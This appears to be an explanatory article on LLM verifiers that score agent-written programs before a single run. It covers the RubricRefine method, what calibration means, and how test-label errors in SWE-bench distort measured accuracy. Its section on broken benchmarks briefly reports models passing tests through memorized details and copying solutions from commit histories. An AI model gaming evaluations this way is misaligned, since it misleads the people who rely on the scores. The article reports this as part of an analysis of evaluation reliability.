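# Do higher verifier scores mean an output is ready to run? Calibration, informativeness and rubric scores

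## Rubric-scored verifiers and the decision to run an output once

A verifier is a model, usually a large language model with a grading prompt, that scores another model's output for correctness. The output is often a short program written to carry out a task, such as planning a trip or decoding a message. The verifier reads the program and gives it a score, which helps determine whether the program is run as it stands, sent back for revision, or rejected in favor of another draft.

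"Verifier" has a stricter sense in formal mathematics, where a verifier checks a proof and its approval establishes that the proof is correct. A language model that grades programs can be wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any procedure that scores a proposed code fix. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the looser term "judge". A judge forms an overall opinion and decides, while a verifier confirms whether something is correct and has to look in more detail. The two differ in aim, and the same model can do either task with a different prompt.

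A rubric is a written list of criteria that the verifier checks the output against. Raghavendra and colleagues have one model explore a code repository and write 13 to 26 criteria for the problem, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). Another model then marks a fix 1 or 0 on each criterion. The score is the weight of the criteria that the fix meets divided by the total weight, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the weights add up to 40 and the fix misses only one must-have criterion, it scores 37/40, or 0.925. Other designs lower the score much more for one serious failure.

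### Why score a program before running it

The obvious way to find out whether a program works is to run it. Programmers routinely do this with tests on a disposable copy of the code. It is harder for an agent, a model that acts through tools, which are documented functions that reach something outside the model, such as a booking system or a database. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents act by writing Python, because one program can call several tools, loop over results and pass values from one call to the next. Their agent sees what its code did and can try again, for up to ten turns.

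In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) let an agent draft and revise its code for as long as its budget allows, but run it at most once per task. They call this single-attempt execution. Five rounds of revision followed by one run count as one attempt.

Their reasons are practical. Some calls cost money or are rate-limited. If a program books a flight and then crashes while booking the hotel, the flight stays booked, and a second run may book it again. The agent may also be unable to see everything the failed run changed. Writing tests does not avoid the problem, because a test that calls the booking tool also makes a booking. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, likewise treats "pre-execution verification" as critical for high-impact tools.

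A second try would also help less than one might expect, because many wrong programs run without raising an error. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) found that when an edit to a source file named its target by line number and the file had shifted by one line, the edit went to the wrong place in 99.1% of cases and raised no error. Althoubi's remedy is a fixed, rule-based check before the action takes effect. For shell commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones but also rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. Such a check only establishes that an action is well formed, and Althoubi expressly leaves aside whether it is the right action for the task.

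That gap is the reason to have a language model read the code. When LeVine and colleagues used a rule-based checker of call signatures in their revision loop, success rates on four OpenAI models were 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 when a language model was the verifier. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated static checker might do better. A verifier could also gather evidence by running code. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models propose checks and review the results, but only a deterministic program can award a pass. However, that workflow starts from several recorded runs of the task, which are unavailable when only one attempt is allowed.

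### The RubricRefine loop

RubricRefine, the method, needs no training. It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the task and the tool documentation and writes a rubric for this one task. The items cover the choice of tools, the form of each call, where each value comes from, and the shape of the final answer. The rubric then stays fixed, so that the target does not move during revision.
2. The generator, in the main experiments the same model under another prompt, writes a program.
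3. The verifier, again the same model, reads the program against the rubric without running it. It returns PASS or FAIL with a reason for each item, a list of critical failures, instructions for revision, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
4. If the score is 10, revision stops. Otherwise the generator receives the task, the documentation, the rubric, its last program and the feedback, and writes a new version.
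5. Revision also stops after five rounds, or after two rounds in a row that fail to beat the best score so far (a "patience" of two).
6. The program with the best score runs, once.

Scores of 4, 7 and 10 would end the loop in the third round, and the third program would run. Scores of 6, 6 and 5 would also end it in the third round, because the loop would have reached its patience limit, and the first program would run. The score determines when revision stops and which program runs, but the loop always runs one, even if the best score is only 6. This seldom matters in practice, since about 90% of tasks reach a 10 by the second round.

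LeVine and colleagues give an example from GPT-4.1. The task is to decode 4d4f5252, which is text shifted by two letters and then converted to hexadecimal. The first program does the steps in the wrong order, undoing the shift before converting from hexadecimal. Every call is valid, so the program would run to the end, but it would print garbage. The verifier fails it on the rubric items for ordering and data flow and gives it 3 out of 10. The second program converts first, which yields MORR, and then shifts back by two to get the right answer, KMPP. The verifier gives it 10 out of 10, and revision stops.

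### What the numbers stand for

The scoring prompt ties the score to the kind of failure that the verifier finds:

| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A required step or tool call is missing |
| 7 at most | The main steps are there, but a critical check fails (ordering, data flow, arguments, final answer) |
| 8 to 9 | The core logic is "execution-ready" and only minor issues remain |
| 10 | All critical items pass, and the program is grounded and robust |

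These scores are ordered labels. The prompt does not instruct the verifier to estimate a chance of success, and a 7 does not mean 70%. Suppose a verifier applied the bands perfectly and the critical checks covered exactly what makes a program right. Every program scored 7 or below would then fail, and every program scored 8 or above would work. If the scores were divided by ten and read as probabilities, 0.7 would be far too high and 0.8 would be too low. Following the instructions more closely would therefore make scores in the middle of the scale less accurate as probabilities.

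No formula computes the score from the PASS and FAIL marks. The caps are only instructions in the prompt, and the verifier picks the number itself. In the decoding example, the program contained both required calls but in the wrong order. The wording of the scale seems to put that at 4 or 5, but the verifier gave it a 3. This did no harm, because any score below 10 leads to another revision, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of a point or two.

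RubricRefine uses a single whole-number score, which is also coarse. Kwok and colleagues found that a standard judge, which gives one number, tied 27% of the time when comparing attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. To get a continuous score, they use a 20-step scale and average the steps, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

### M3ToolEval and the headline result

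The main test is M3ToolEval, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for tasks that need several tools together. The original has 82 hand-written tasks in five domains, including web browsing, and counts an answer as right only if it matches the known solution exactly. LeVine and colleagues report on 48 tasks in four families: 15 on travel planning, 8 on decoding messages, 8 on DNA sequences and 17 on trade calculations. Their success rates are not comparable with those in the original paper because they use fewer tasks and allow one live attempt instead of ten turns.

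They ran each of seven models ten times, with a single pass (write one program and run it) and with the full loop.

| Model | Single pass | RubricRefine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The loop scored higher in all seventy paired trials, by at least 0.083, or four tasks out of 48. The gain varied by task family. With GPT-4.1, the success rate rose from 0.47 to 0.89 on travel planning, where three calls have to fit together, but stayed at 0.75 on trade calculation. On API-Bank, a benchmark made up mostly of single calls, the loop did slightly worse than a single pass with all four models LeVine and colleagues tried.

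The verifier supplies a score and a list of what is wrong, and the loop that raised mean success from 0.62 to 0.86 uses both. When LeVine and colleagues used only the score, to pick the best of five independent drafts, mean success was 0.69. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the comments and the rewriting. The 0.86 result shows that the whole loop works on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about the score alone.

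### The claim about first-round scores

The evidence about the number appears in a discussion of why the loop stops improving so soon. On the four OpenAI models, a second round raises success by 0.17 on average, and further rounds add almost nothing. The repair may have worked, leaving little to fix, or the generator may be unable to write a meaningfully different program after one revision, however good the feedback.

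LeVine and colleagues concede that the curve cannot fully rule out the possibility that the generator had run out of improvements. They argue against this explanation with what they call the calibration result. Programs that score 10 in the first round are correct more often than programs that score lower, "suggesting that the verifier's signal is informative" and that the plateau reflects successful repair. They fairly present this as indirect evidence.

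The first round is a sensible place to look because no program has yet been revised to raise its score from this verifier. However, using only the first round leaves less evidence. On the OpenAI models, between 33% and 38% of tasks stop in that round. For Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reported share is 0%, so those two models provide practically no first-round scores of 10 to compare.

The claim treats three questions as one, but their answers can differ, as an invented example shows. Of 100 first-round programs, 40 receive a score of 10, and 28 of those work. The other 60 receive a score of 5, and 24 of those work.

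A score is calibrated when, among outputs that score s on a scale from 0 to 1, a fraction s is correct. The rubric score here is not calibrated, because a 10 converts to 1.0 but only 70% of the outputs that score 10 are correct.

The score discriminates to some degree, that is, it helps separate working programs from broken ones, whatever its numerical values. Of the 52 working programs, 28 (54%) score 10, compared with 12 of the 48 broken ones (25%). LeVine and colleagues' comparison, which finds a higher success rate at 10 than below it, also concerns discrimination, although they put it under the heading of calibration.

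Whether the score is good enough to act on depends on the 70% success rate and on how much harm a failed run does. For a free lookup, 70% may be enough. If a failed run loses nine times what a successful one gains, running the program is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. In RubricRefine, a score of 10 immediately ends revision, so the 70% should also be compared with the success rate after one more round. If another revision would have raised those forty programs to 80% with little extra work, stopping at 10 was a mistake, even though the programs that scored 10 did better than the rest.

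## What "execution-ready" means and how it is established

A program is execution-ready if running it now would do what the task requires. To find out how often high-scoring programs are execution-ready, researchers have to determine this for each program. In practice, they check easier properties that are similar to execution-readiness but not the same.

A program is executable if it runs to the end without an error. In an example from LeVine and colleagues, a traveler wants a hotel with a gym but no pool. The first draft passes "-pool" to the booking tool as a preference. The call would run, but the tool has no documented option for excluding a feature, so the traveler could still get a hotel with a pool. The second draft asks only for a gym, then filters out hotels with pools.

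A program complies with the documentation if its calls match the documented names, arguments and return values. A compliant program can still do the wrong thing, such as book a room in the wrong city. Programs can also work without complying. RubricRefine's scoring prompt requires named arguments, as in `caesar_decode(message=text, shift=2)`, so a call that passes them by position, such as `caesar_decode(text, 2)`, fails the check even though Python accepts both. The prompts also rule out adding two prices with a plus sign if the documentation lists a tool for sums. Some programs will therefore score below 10 for reasons unrelated to whether they work.

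Passing the available tests is stronger evidence, but only about the cases that somebody thought to test.

Whether a program is safe to run is a separate question from whether it does what the task requires. A program can print the right itinerary after charging the traveler's card twice, and a wrong program that only looks up prices does little harm. A program that does something the instructions forbid has not done what the task requires, but the definition doesn't cover hazards that nobody mentioned. LeVine and colleagues list breaches of safety and policy constraints among the failures that concern them, but their main success measure depends only on the final value.

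The word "now" matters because a program that works at noon can fail an hour later if a login session has expired or the last room has been booked. LeVine and colleagues found a similar problem on AppWorld, a simulated environment of nine applications in which an agent acts over up to eight turns. Each block of code inherits variables from earlier blocks, and revisions sometimes renamed or dropped those variables, which made the code crash. Refinement caused about twice as many execution failures as it repaired, until they added a list of the live variables to the prompts and rejected revisions that referred to any others.

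Under RubricRefine's scoring prompt, the verifier may not report a critical failure solely because something cannot be verified without running the code. This favors approval when the verifier lacks information, so a score of 10 means, at most, that the verifier found nothing wrong in what it could read.

### The program that ran cleanly and scored 3

LeVine and colleagues' decoding task, in which 4d4f5252 should become KMPP, shows the gap between executable and execution-ready, and how hard it can be to say what a task requires. The two-letter shift in the task is a Caesar cipher.

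| | First program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Undo the cipher, then convert | Convert, then undo the cipher |
| Intermediate value | 4b4d5252 | MORR |
| Printed value | KMRR | KMPP |
| Rubric score | 3 | 10 |

LeVine and colleagues describe the first program's output only as garbage. The values in the table come from working through the benchmark's functions by hand. The cipher function, which appears in a run log from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shifts letters (d becomes b and f becomes d) and leaves digits unchanged. The conversion function, from another Ai2 log, then turns each pair of characters into a letter. If LeVine and colleagues ran the same functions, the first program printed KMRR.

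The program did not crash, so Self-Debug, a method that revises a program after a crash, would not have revised it. The verifier passed the items on types, shift size and print format, so its feedback directed the generator to the order of the steps.

In the task as LeVine and colleagues quote it, however, the message was "first converted to hexadecimal, then encoded with a Caesar cipher". A program should therefore undo the cipher first, as the first program did. KMRR in hexadecimal is 4b4d5252, and shifting the letters in that string two places forward gives 4d4f5252, which is the input. KMPP is the right answer if the message was shifted first, to MORR, and then converted to hexadecimal. Both orders produce the same input, so only the task's wording determines which answer is right.

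Going by the quoted wording, the program that scored 3 did what the task asked, and the benchmark's answer is wrong. The rubric required the order that produces the benchmark's answer, so the score of 10 counts as correct. This is only one task, but whenever a rubric and an answer key are based on the same misreading of a task, comparing scores with answers will hide the mistake and make the scores look reliable.

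### What researchers count as correct

A calibration study compares each score with a label, a verdict of correct or incorrect that the researchers treat as the truth. Research on agents commonly uses four kinds of label.

| Benchmark | An output counts as correct if | Wrong outputs this can accept | Right outputs this can reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3ToolEval | The printed value exactly matches the stored answer | A lucky value, or a right value with harmful side effects | A right value with extra text around it |
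| API-Bank | The next call uses the expected tool and its result passes a check | A good call in a plan that fails later | Another call that would also have served the user |
| AppWorld | The finished episode passes checks on the state of the applications | An episode with damage that no check covers | A good outcome that the checks did not anticipate |
| SWE-bench | The code change passes hidden tests | A change with a fault that the tests never reach | A working change that differs from the one the tests expect |

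LeVine and colleagues measured calibration only on M3ToolEval, so their results cover whether the program prints the stored answer, not whether its calls did anything unwanted along the way. Exact matching would also fail a correct number with a label in front, which is why their rubric prompt includes a warning against printing "Length:" before a number.

Calibration would also be hard to measure on AppWorld, because the verifier scores each turn's block of code but the label covers the whole episode. When an episode fails, the label does not show which block was at fault.

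In software engineering, the usual label comes from SWE-bench, which collects resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and with regression tests that should pass both before and after. The model sees neither set, and its patch has to pass both. Raghavendra and colleagues use this label to judge their rubric scores. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) also train a verifier on agent runs labeled by the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing. They measure its calibration on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had screened for quality. Faulty tests can therefore affect both what the verifier learns and how well calibrated it appears. Shum and colleagues warn that tests from real repositories are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue.

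### How often the tests are wrong

The screening of SWE-bench Verified did not remove all the bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

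In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests enforce implementation details that the description does not specify. One test file for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another one fails at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality that the description leaves out. The tests for one function in SymPy, a mathematics library, cover three separate issues, so a model that correctly fixes the only one described can still fail.

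The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. The sample also favours tests that reject good patches, because it was chosen from problems that a model often fails. Tests that accept bad patches make a problem easier to pass, which tends to keep it out of the sample.

Models sometimes pass flawed tests by using memorized information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests depend on a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the web framework Django. A verifier given only the description and the code has no good basis for scoring that patch above one that omits the parameter.

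OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

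The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1%. These faults are easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad patch passes. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no closer review, so the true share could be higher.

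Models can pass broken tasks. According to OpenAI, the pass rate of frontier models on these 731 tasks rose to 80.3%. If between 27.4% and 34.1% of the tasks are broken, then at least 8% to 14% of all tasks were both broken and passed. The tests may have been lax, or the model may have guessed or remembered what they required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Such copying invalidates a comparison of coding skill, but it matters less for judging a verifier, since a copied patch may well be correct.

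### What label errors do to measured accuracy

The audits count broken tasks, but a calibration study needs the number of mislabeled outputs. The two numbers differ because a broken task can still label some outputs correctly. For example, a test that requires a particular function name mislabels working patches without that name, but it still correctly fails patches that do not work.

Even modest label errors can distort measured calibration. In an invented example, 1,000 programs score 0.95 and exactly 950 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. The tests reject 10% of right programs and accept 2% of wrong ones, so 855 of the 950 right programs pass, along with 1 of the 50 wrong ones. Measured accuracy is therefore 85.6%, and the score appears overconfident by 9.4 percentage points.

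In general, if a share *p* of programs is right, and the tests reject a share *a* of the right ones and accept a share *b* of the wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If 20% of the programs in a group are correct, the same tests pass 19.6% of the group, which is close to the true rate. The error is mostly at high scores, which are the ones people want to act on. Even if every top-scored program were correct, the tests would pass only 90% of them.

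Lax tests instead make outputs look correct more often than they are. If tests accept every correct program but also 20% of wrong ones, a group that is 70% correct will measure as 76% correct. A rubric that catches real faults in patches that pass such tests, as Raghavendra and colleagues' rubrics sometimes seem to, is then counted as wrong for marking those patches down.

A researcher who knew both error rates could recover the true accuracy:

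*p* = (measured accuracy − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

This needs error rates for the particular group of outputs, since those rates may change with the score. They probably will if the verifier and the tests favor the same features, such as resemblance to the original human fix. A verifier trained on test results, like that of Shum and colleagues, could learn to favor the same features as the tests. If it learned the tests in the example perfectly, its scores for the 1,000 programs would average 0.856. It would look perfectly calibrated but underestimate how many of the programs work.

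### When the rubric enforces a wrong specification

Faulty labels can make a good score look bad, and a faulty rubric makes the score misleading. RubricRefine builds its rubric from the task and the tool documentation, and prompts the verifier to assume that the tools work correctly and to judge calls against the documentation.

LeVine and colleagues tested how far this depends on good documentation, using GPT-4o on M3ToolEval with ten trials per condition. They changed only the documentation the model saw, not the tools, stored answers or evaluation, so every task remained solvable. In some conditions they cut off the last part of each tool's description but kept its signature, the line that lists its parameters. In another they left the descriptions alone and replaced every parameter name with a generic one such as `arg0` or `arg1`.

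| Documentation | Single pass | RubricRefine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.713 | 0.831 | +0.119 |
| Last 25% of descriptions cut | 0.377 | 0.592 | +0.215 |
| Last 50% cut | 0.365 | 0.550 | +0.185 |
| Last 75% cut | 0.352 | 0.560 | +0.208 |
| Parameter names scrambled | 0.600 | 0.421 | −0.179 |

Shorter descriptions hurt both methods badly, but RubricRefine still did better than the single pass. LeVine and colleagues attribute that lead to the intact signatures. With scrambled names, the single pass dropped by 0.113 and RubricRefine by 0.410. The 95% confidence intervals for all five differences exclude zero.

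The decoding tool shows how this can happen. The real function takes `message` and `shift`, but the scrambled documentation lists `arg0` and `arg1`. A generator working alone may happen to use the real names, or may pass the values by position, which works whatever the names are. But the rubric requires the false names, so the verifier fails a working call. The generator then rewrites it as `caesar_decode(arg0=text, arg1=2)`, which complies fully with the documentation but crashes.

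LeVine and colleagues reported only success rates under these conditions, not calibration, so we don't know how often a 10 was wrong. We can set a rough upper limit by assuming that 90% of tasks still ended with a 10, about the share that reached one by the second round in the main experiments. At most 47% (0.421/0.9) of those programs could then have worked with scrambled names, and the limit with shortened descriptions would be 61% to 66%. RubricRefine could therefore keep its advantage over a single pass even as its top score became much less trustworthy. But the verifier may instead have given far fewer 10s, and the top score might then have remained reliable.

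A rubric can be wrong even when the documentation is accurate. On API-Bank, LeVine and colleagues found 62 cases in which a single pass chose the correct call and RubricRefine did not. In 69% of them, the rubric had led the generator to choose the wrong tool. In 17 cases, the correct next step was to cancel a registration that had been changed earlier in the dialogue, but the loop replaced the cancellation with another change. The rubric writer had no access to the current step of the conversation. A generic rubric that did not list specific tools avoided between 50% and 91% of these errors, depending on the model.

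LeVine and colleagues propose two safeguards but test neither. The first is to compare the documented signatures with the tools' actual definitions before writing the rubric, which would catch scrambled names but not the mistaken registration change. The second is to treat a large difference between the original and revised programs as a reason for caution. That could catch both errors, but successful repairs also change programs, and on the OpenAI models about two-thirds of tasks go through at least one revision. Where documentation may be out of date or machine-generated, they advise against letting the rubric score alone decide whether a program runs.

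## Calibration: when a score can be read as a probability, and how this is measured

Written as a formula, calibration means that, for every value *s* that the verifier gives,

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*.

The left side is the probability that an output is correct, given that it scored *s*. The definition applies to groups of outputs, so one failed program with a score of 0.8 doesn't show that the verifier is miscalibrated. Scores of 0 and 1 are exceptions because they imply certainty, which a single counterexample refutes.

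The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) consider a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day. The forecaster is well-calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the same holds for every other forecast probability, so that users can take the numbers "at face value". Murphy had already separated this property, which he called reliability, from the others that affect the quality of a set of forecasts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

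Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the definition to classifiers, where the forecast is a network's confidence in its answer. On CIFAR-100, a set of labeled images, the average confidence of a five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily better calibrated.

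### Where the number comes from

A weather forecaster states a probability, but verifiers produce scores in several ways, most of which don't involve asking for one. The table shows what four methods might return for the same invented program.

| Method | What the verifier returns | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated integer | 8 out of 10 | 0.80 |
| Share of criteria | 9 of 12 criteria passed | 0.75 |
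| Probability of a YES token | YES, with probability 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Expectation over score tokens | 60% on a rating of 20 and 40% on a rating of 10, out of 20 | 0.79 |

These numbers cannot all be the probability that the program works.

The simplest method, which RubricRefine uses, is to ask the model for an integer score. This works with any model. A prompt can also ask for a percentage confidence, but *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models consistently overstated their confidence.

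The share of criteria passed measures how much of a checklist an output meets. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a model mark each item in a text-scoring rubric as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), then divide the total by the maximum. Marks of 2, 1 and 0 on three items give 3/6, or 0.5.

The remaining methods use the model's token probabilities. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a verifier ends its answer with YES or NO, the probability it assigned to YES can serve as the score.

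Qi and colleagues tested how informative the probability of the answer token is. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether summaries were consistent with news articles, and whether evidence from Wikipedia or biomedical abstracts supported a claim. The model wrote its analysis and verdict in JSON. Between 99.4% and 100% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.999. On the Wikipedia claims, 95% of the wrong verdicts also had a probability above 0.999, so a probability of 0.999 did not mean an error rate of one in a thousand.

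On three Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. A randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one only 32% to 49% of the time, where 50% is chance. This result is about the judge's confidence in its verdict, not a score for the output. A judge that is usually right but slightly more confident when it is wrong will still say YES mostly to good outputs, but its token probabilities will not help anyone find its mistakes.

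Token probabilities did much better on some rubrics that Qi and colleagues use at Indeed, a job-search company. On a rubric that checks whether a text makes any claims about a candidate, the same comparison favored the correct verdict 91% of the time. But the judge was right on 98.7% of the 476 examples, so the 91% figure is based on about six errors.

Qi and colleagues' own method scores the judge's written analysis by checking whether each step agrees with the verdict, how one-sided the findings are, and whether quotations appear in the source. With GPT-4.1-mini, it ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones 72% to 91% of the time on the three public datasets. It can miss errors when a judge argues consistently for a wrong conclusion. In 59% of the errors on the Wikipedia claims, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict.

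The last row of the table shows the probability-weighted average that Kwok and colleagues use. The average rating is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. Rescaling so that the lowest rating, 1, becomes 0 and the highest, 20, becomes 1 gives a score of 0.79. Kwok and colleagues then average such scores over several criteria and repeated runs.

In one case, the same correct and incorrect attempts at a database task were scored 100 times. A judge with a five-point scale tied them 88 times and scored the correct attempt higher 12 times. Averaging over the same five ratings produced no ties and scored the correct attempt higher 69 times, and a 20-step scale raised this to 77. In the other 23 runs, the 20-step scale gave the incorrect attempt the higher score, which the first judge never did.

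Kwok and colleagues say finer scales give "better-calibrated" scores, by which they mean that the scores of correct and incorrect attempts are further apart. They measure the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation, which rose from 0.775 to 0.799. This does not test whether attempts with a score of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time.

Their method also makes it difficult to read the scores as probabilities. The prompt shows the verifier two attempts side by side, so an attempt's score may depend on the attempt it is paired with. They then convert the difference between the two scores, *d*, into a probability that one attempt is better, using 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, this probability cannot exceed about 0.73, even if one attempt gets the highest possible score and the other the lowest. This limit is harmless for ranking attempts, which is what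 they use the probability for.

Averaging repeated runs does not solve the problem either. As Kwok and colleagues note, it reduces random variation but leaves bias unchanged. If a verifier rates broken programs too highly every time, the average will be too high as well.

Token probabilities are also not always available. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did not provide them, nor did OpenAI's reasoning models when reasoning was on. Kwok and colleagues offer a two-stage workaround for such models, but many users will have only a score stated as an integer or a list of passed criteria.

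### Why dividing by ten does not give a probability

RubricRefine's scores are ordered labels, but LeVine and colleagues measure their calibration by dividing each score by its maximum and treating the result as a confidence.

The choice of how to convert scores to probabilities is arbitrary. RubricRefine's lowest score is 1, so dividing by 10 gives even the worst program a probability of 0.10. Kwok and colleagues' conversion maps the lowest score to 0, so a 7 becomes 0.67 instead of 0.70.

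The share of criteria met has the same problem. A travel plan that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9, but it will fail if the criterion it misses is the right destination. A perfect score can also mislead. Suppose a program has to meet all ten criteria, and each PASS mark is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. If all ten are marked PASS, the score is 1.0, but the chance that all ten marks are right is 0.95^10, or about 0.60.

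Dividing by ten is therefore a guess about how the verifier behaves. The guess may be good, but checking it requires outputs whose correctness is known.

### A reliability table for 100 outputs

Suppose a verifier scores 100 outputs and researchers then run all of them.

| Score | Outputs | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap | Share of outputs × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
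| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 0.64 | | 0.13 |

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against score. With perfect calibration, every point would lie on the diagonal, but here all three points fall below it. The diagram does not show how many outputs each point represents, so researchers often add a histogram.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the table in one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each group, or bin:

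ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.13.

For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.20.

ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. In this example, every score is too high. The average score is 0.77, but only 64% of the outputs are correct. Underconfidence must account for nearly all of the 0.115 ECE that Qi and colleagues report on one rubric, although they attribute it to overconfidence. The judge was right 99.6% of the time on that rubric, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.004 of the error.

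The Brier score is the average squared difference between the verifier's score for each output and that output's outcome, counting a correct output as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower values are better.

- At 1.0, the 45 correct outputs add nothing and the 5 incorrect ones add 1 each, for a total of 5.
- At 0.7, the 15 correct outputs add 0.09 each and the 15 incorrect ones add 0.49 each, for a total of 8.7.
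- At 0.3, the 4 correct outputs add 0.49 each and the 16 incorrect ones add 0.09 each, for a total of 3.4.

The sum is 17.1, so the Brier score is 0.171. It also depends on how well the scores distinguish correct from incorrect outputs, which Murphy's partition measures as a separate term.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected result only by giving the true probability. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty for an incorrect output with a score of 1.0 is infinite. Five such outputs make it useless here, as it will be for any verifier that sometimes gives an incorrect output a score of 1.0.

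### Bins, small samples and crowded top scores

RubricRefine gives only ten possible scores, so each can have its own bin. Continuous scores, such as those of Kwok and colleagues, must be grouped, and the choice of groups can change how well calibrated they appear. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.

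Wide bins can also hide calibration errors. Suppose 50 outputs score 0.6 and 80% of them are correct, while another 50 score 0.8 and only 60% are correct. With separate bins, ECE is 0.20. In a single bin, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.70, so ECE is zero, even though the higher-scoring outputs are correct less often.

Small samples inflate ECE. If the three groups in the reliability table had scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and these were exactly the true success rates, each group would still contain a few too many or too few correct outputs by chance. Because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, these chance errors add up instead of canceling. The true ECE would be zero, but samples of 100 outputs would give an average of about 0.05, and samples of 10,000 would give about 0.005.

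LeVine and colleagues used 240 scored programs for GPT-4.1-mini and another 240 for GPT-4.1. If 240 programs were spread evenly over the ten scores, even a perfectly calibrated verifier would show an ECE of about 0.06. Their programs may be spread much less evenly, which would change this figure. The bias also shrinks when the true gaps are large, because chance then rarely reverses their direction. It is most misleading in comparisons of two well-calibrated verifiers that use samples of different sizes.

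One correction subtracts the amount that chance adds to each bin's squared gap, which is about *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) for a bin with *n* outputs and observed accuracy *a*. This lowers the squared gap for the outputs that scored 0.7 from 0.040 to 0.031, and the weighted average over the whole table from 0.0190 to 0.0138. The typical error, which is the square root of that average, falls from 0.138 to 0.118.

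A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE is due to chance. Researchers treat each score as the true probability, draw random outcomes, compute ECE, and repeat this many times. If the measured ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated values, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

Another difficulty is that rubric scores often pile up at the maximum, so ECE can be low even when lower scores are badly calibrated. Suppose 950 programs score 1.0 and 931 of them work, while 50 score 0.7 and only 10 of them work. ECE is just 0.044, although the score of 0.7 is 0.5 too high. This may not matter to someone who acts only on the top score, but it will badly mislead anyone who reads 0.7 as a 70% chance that the program works.

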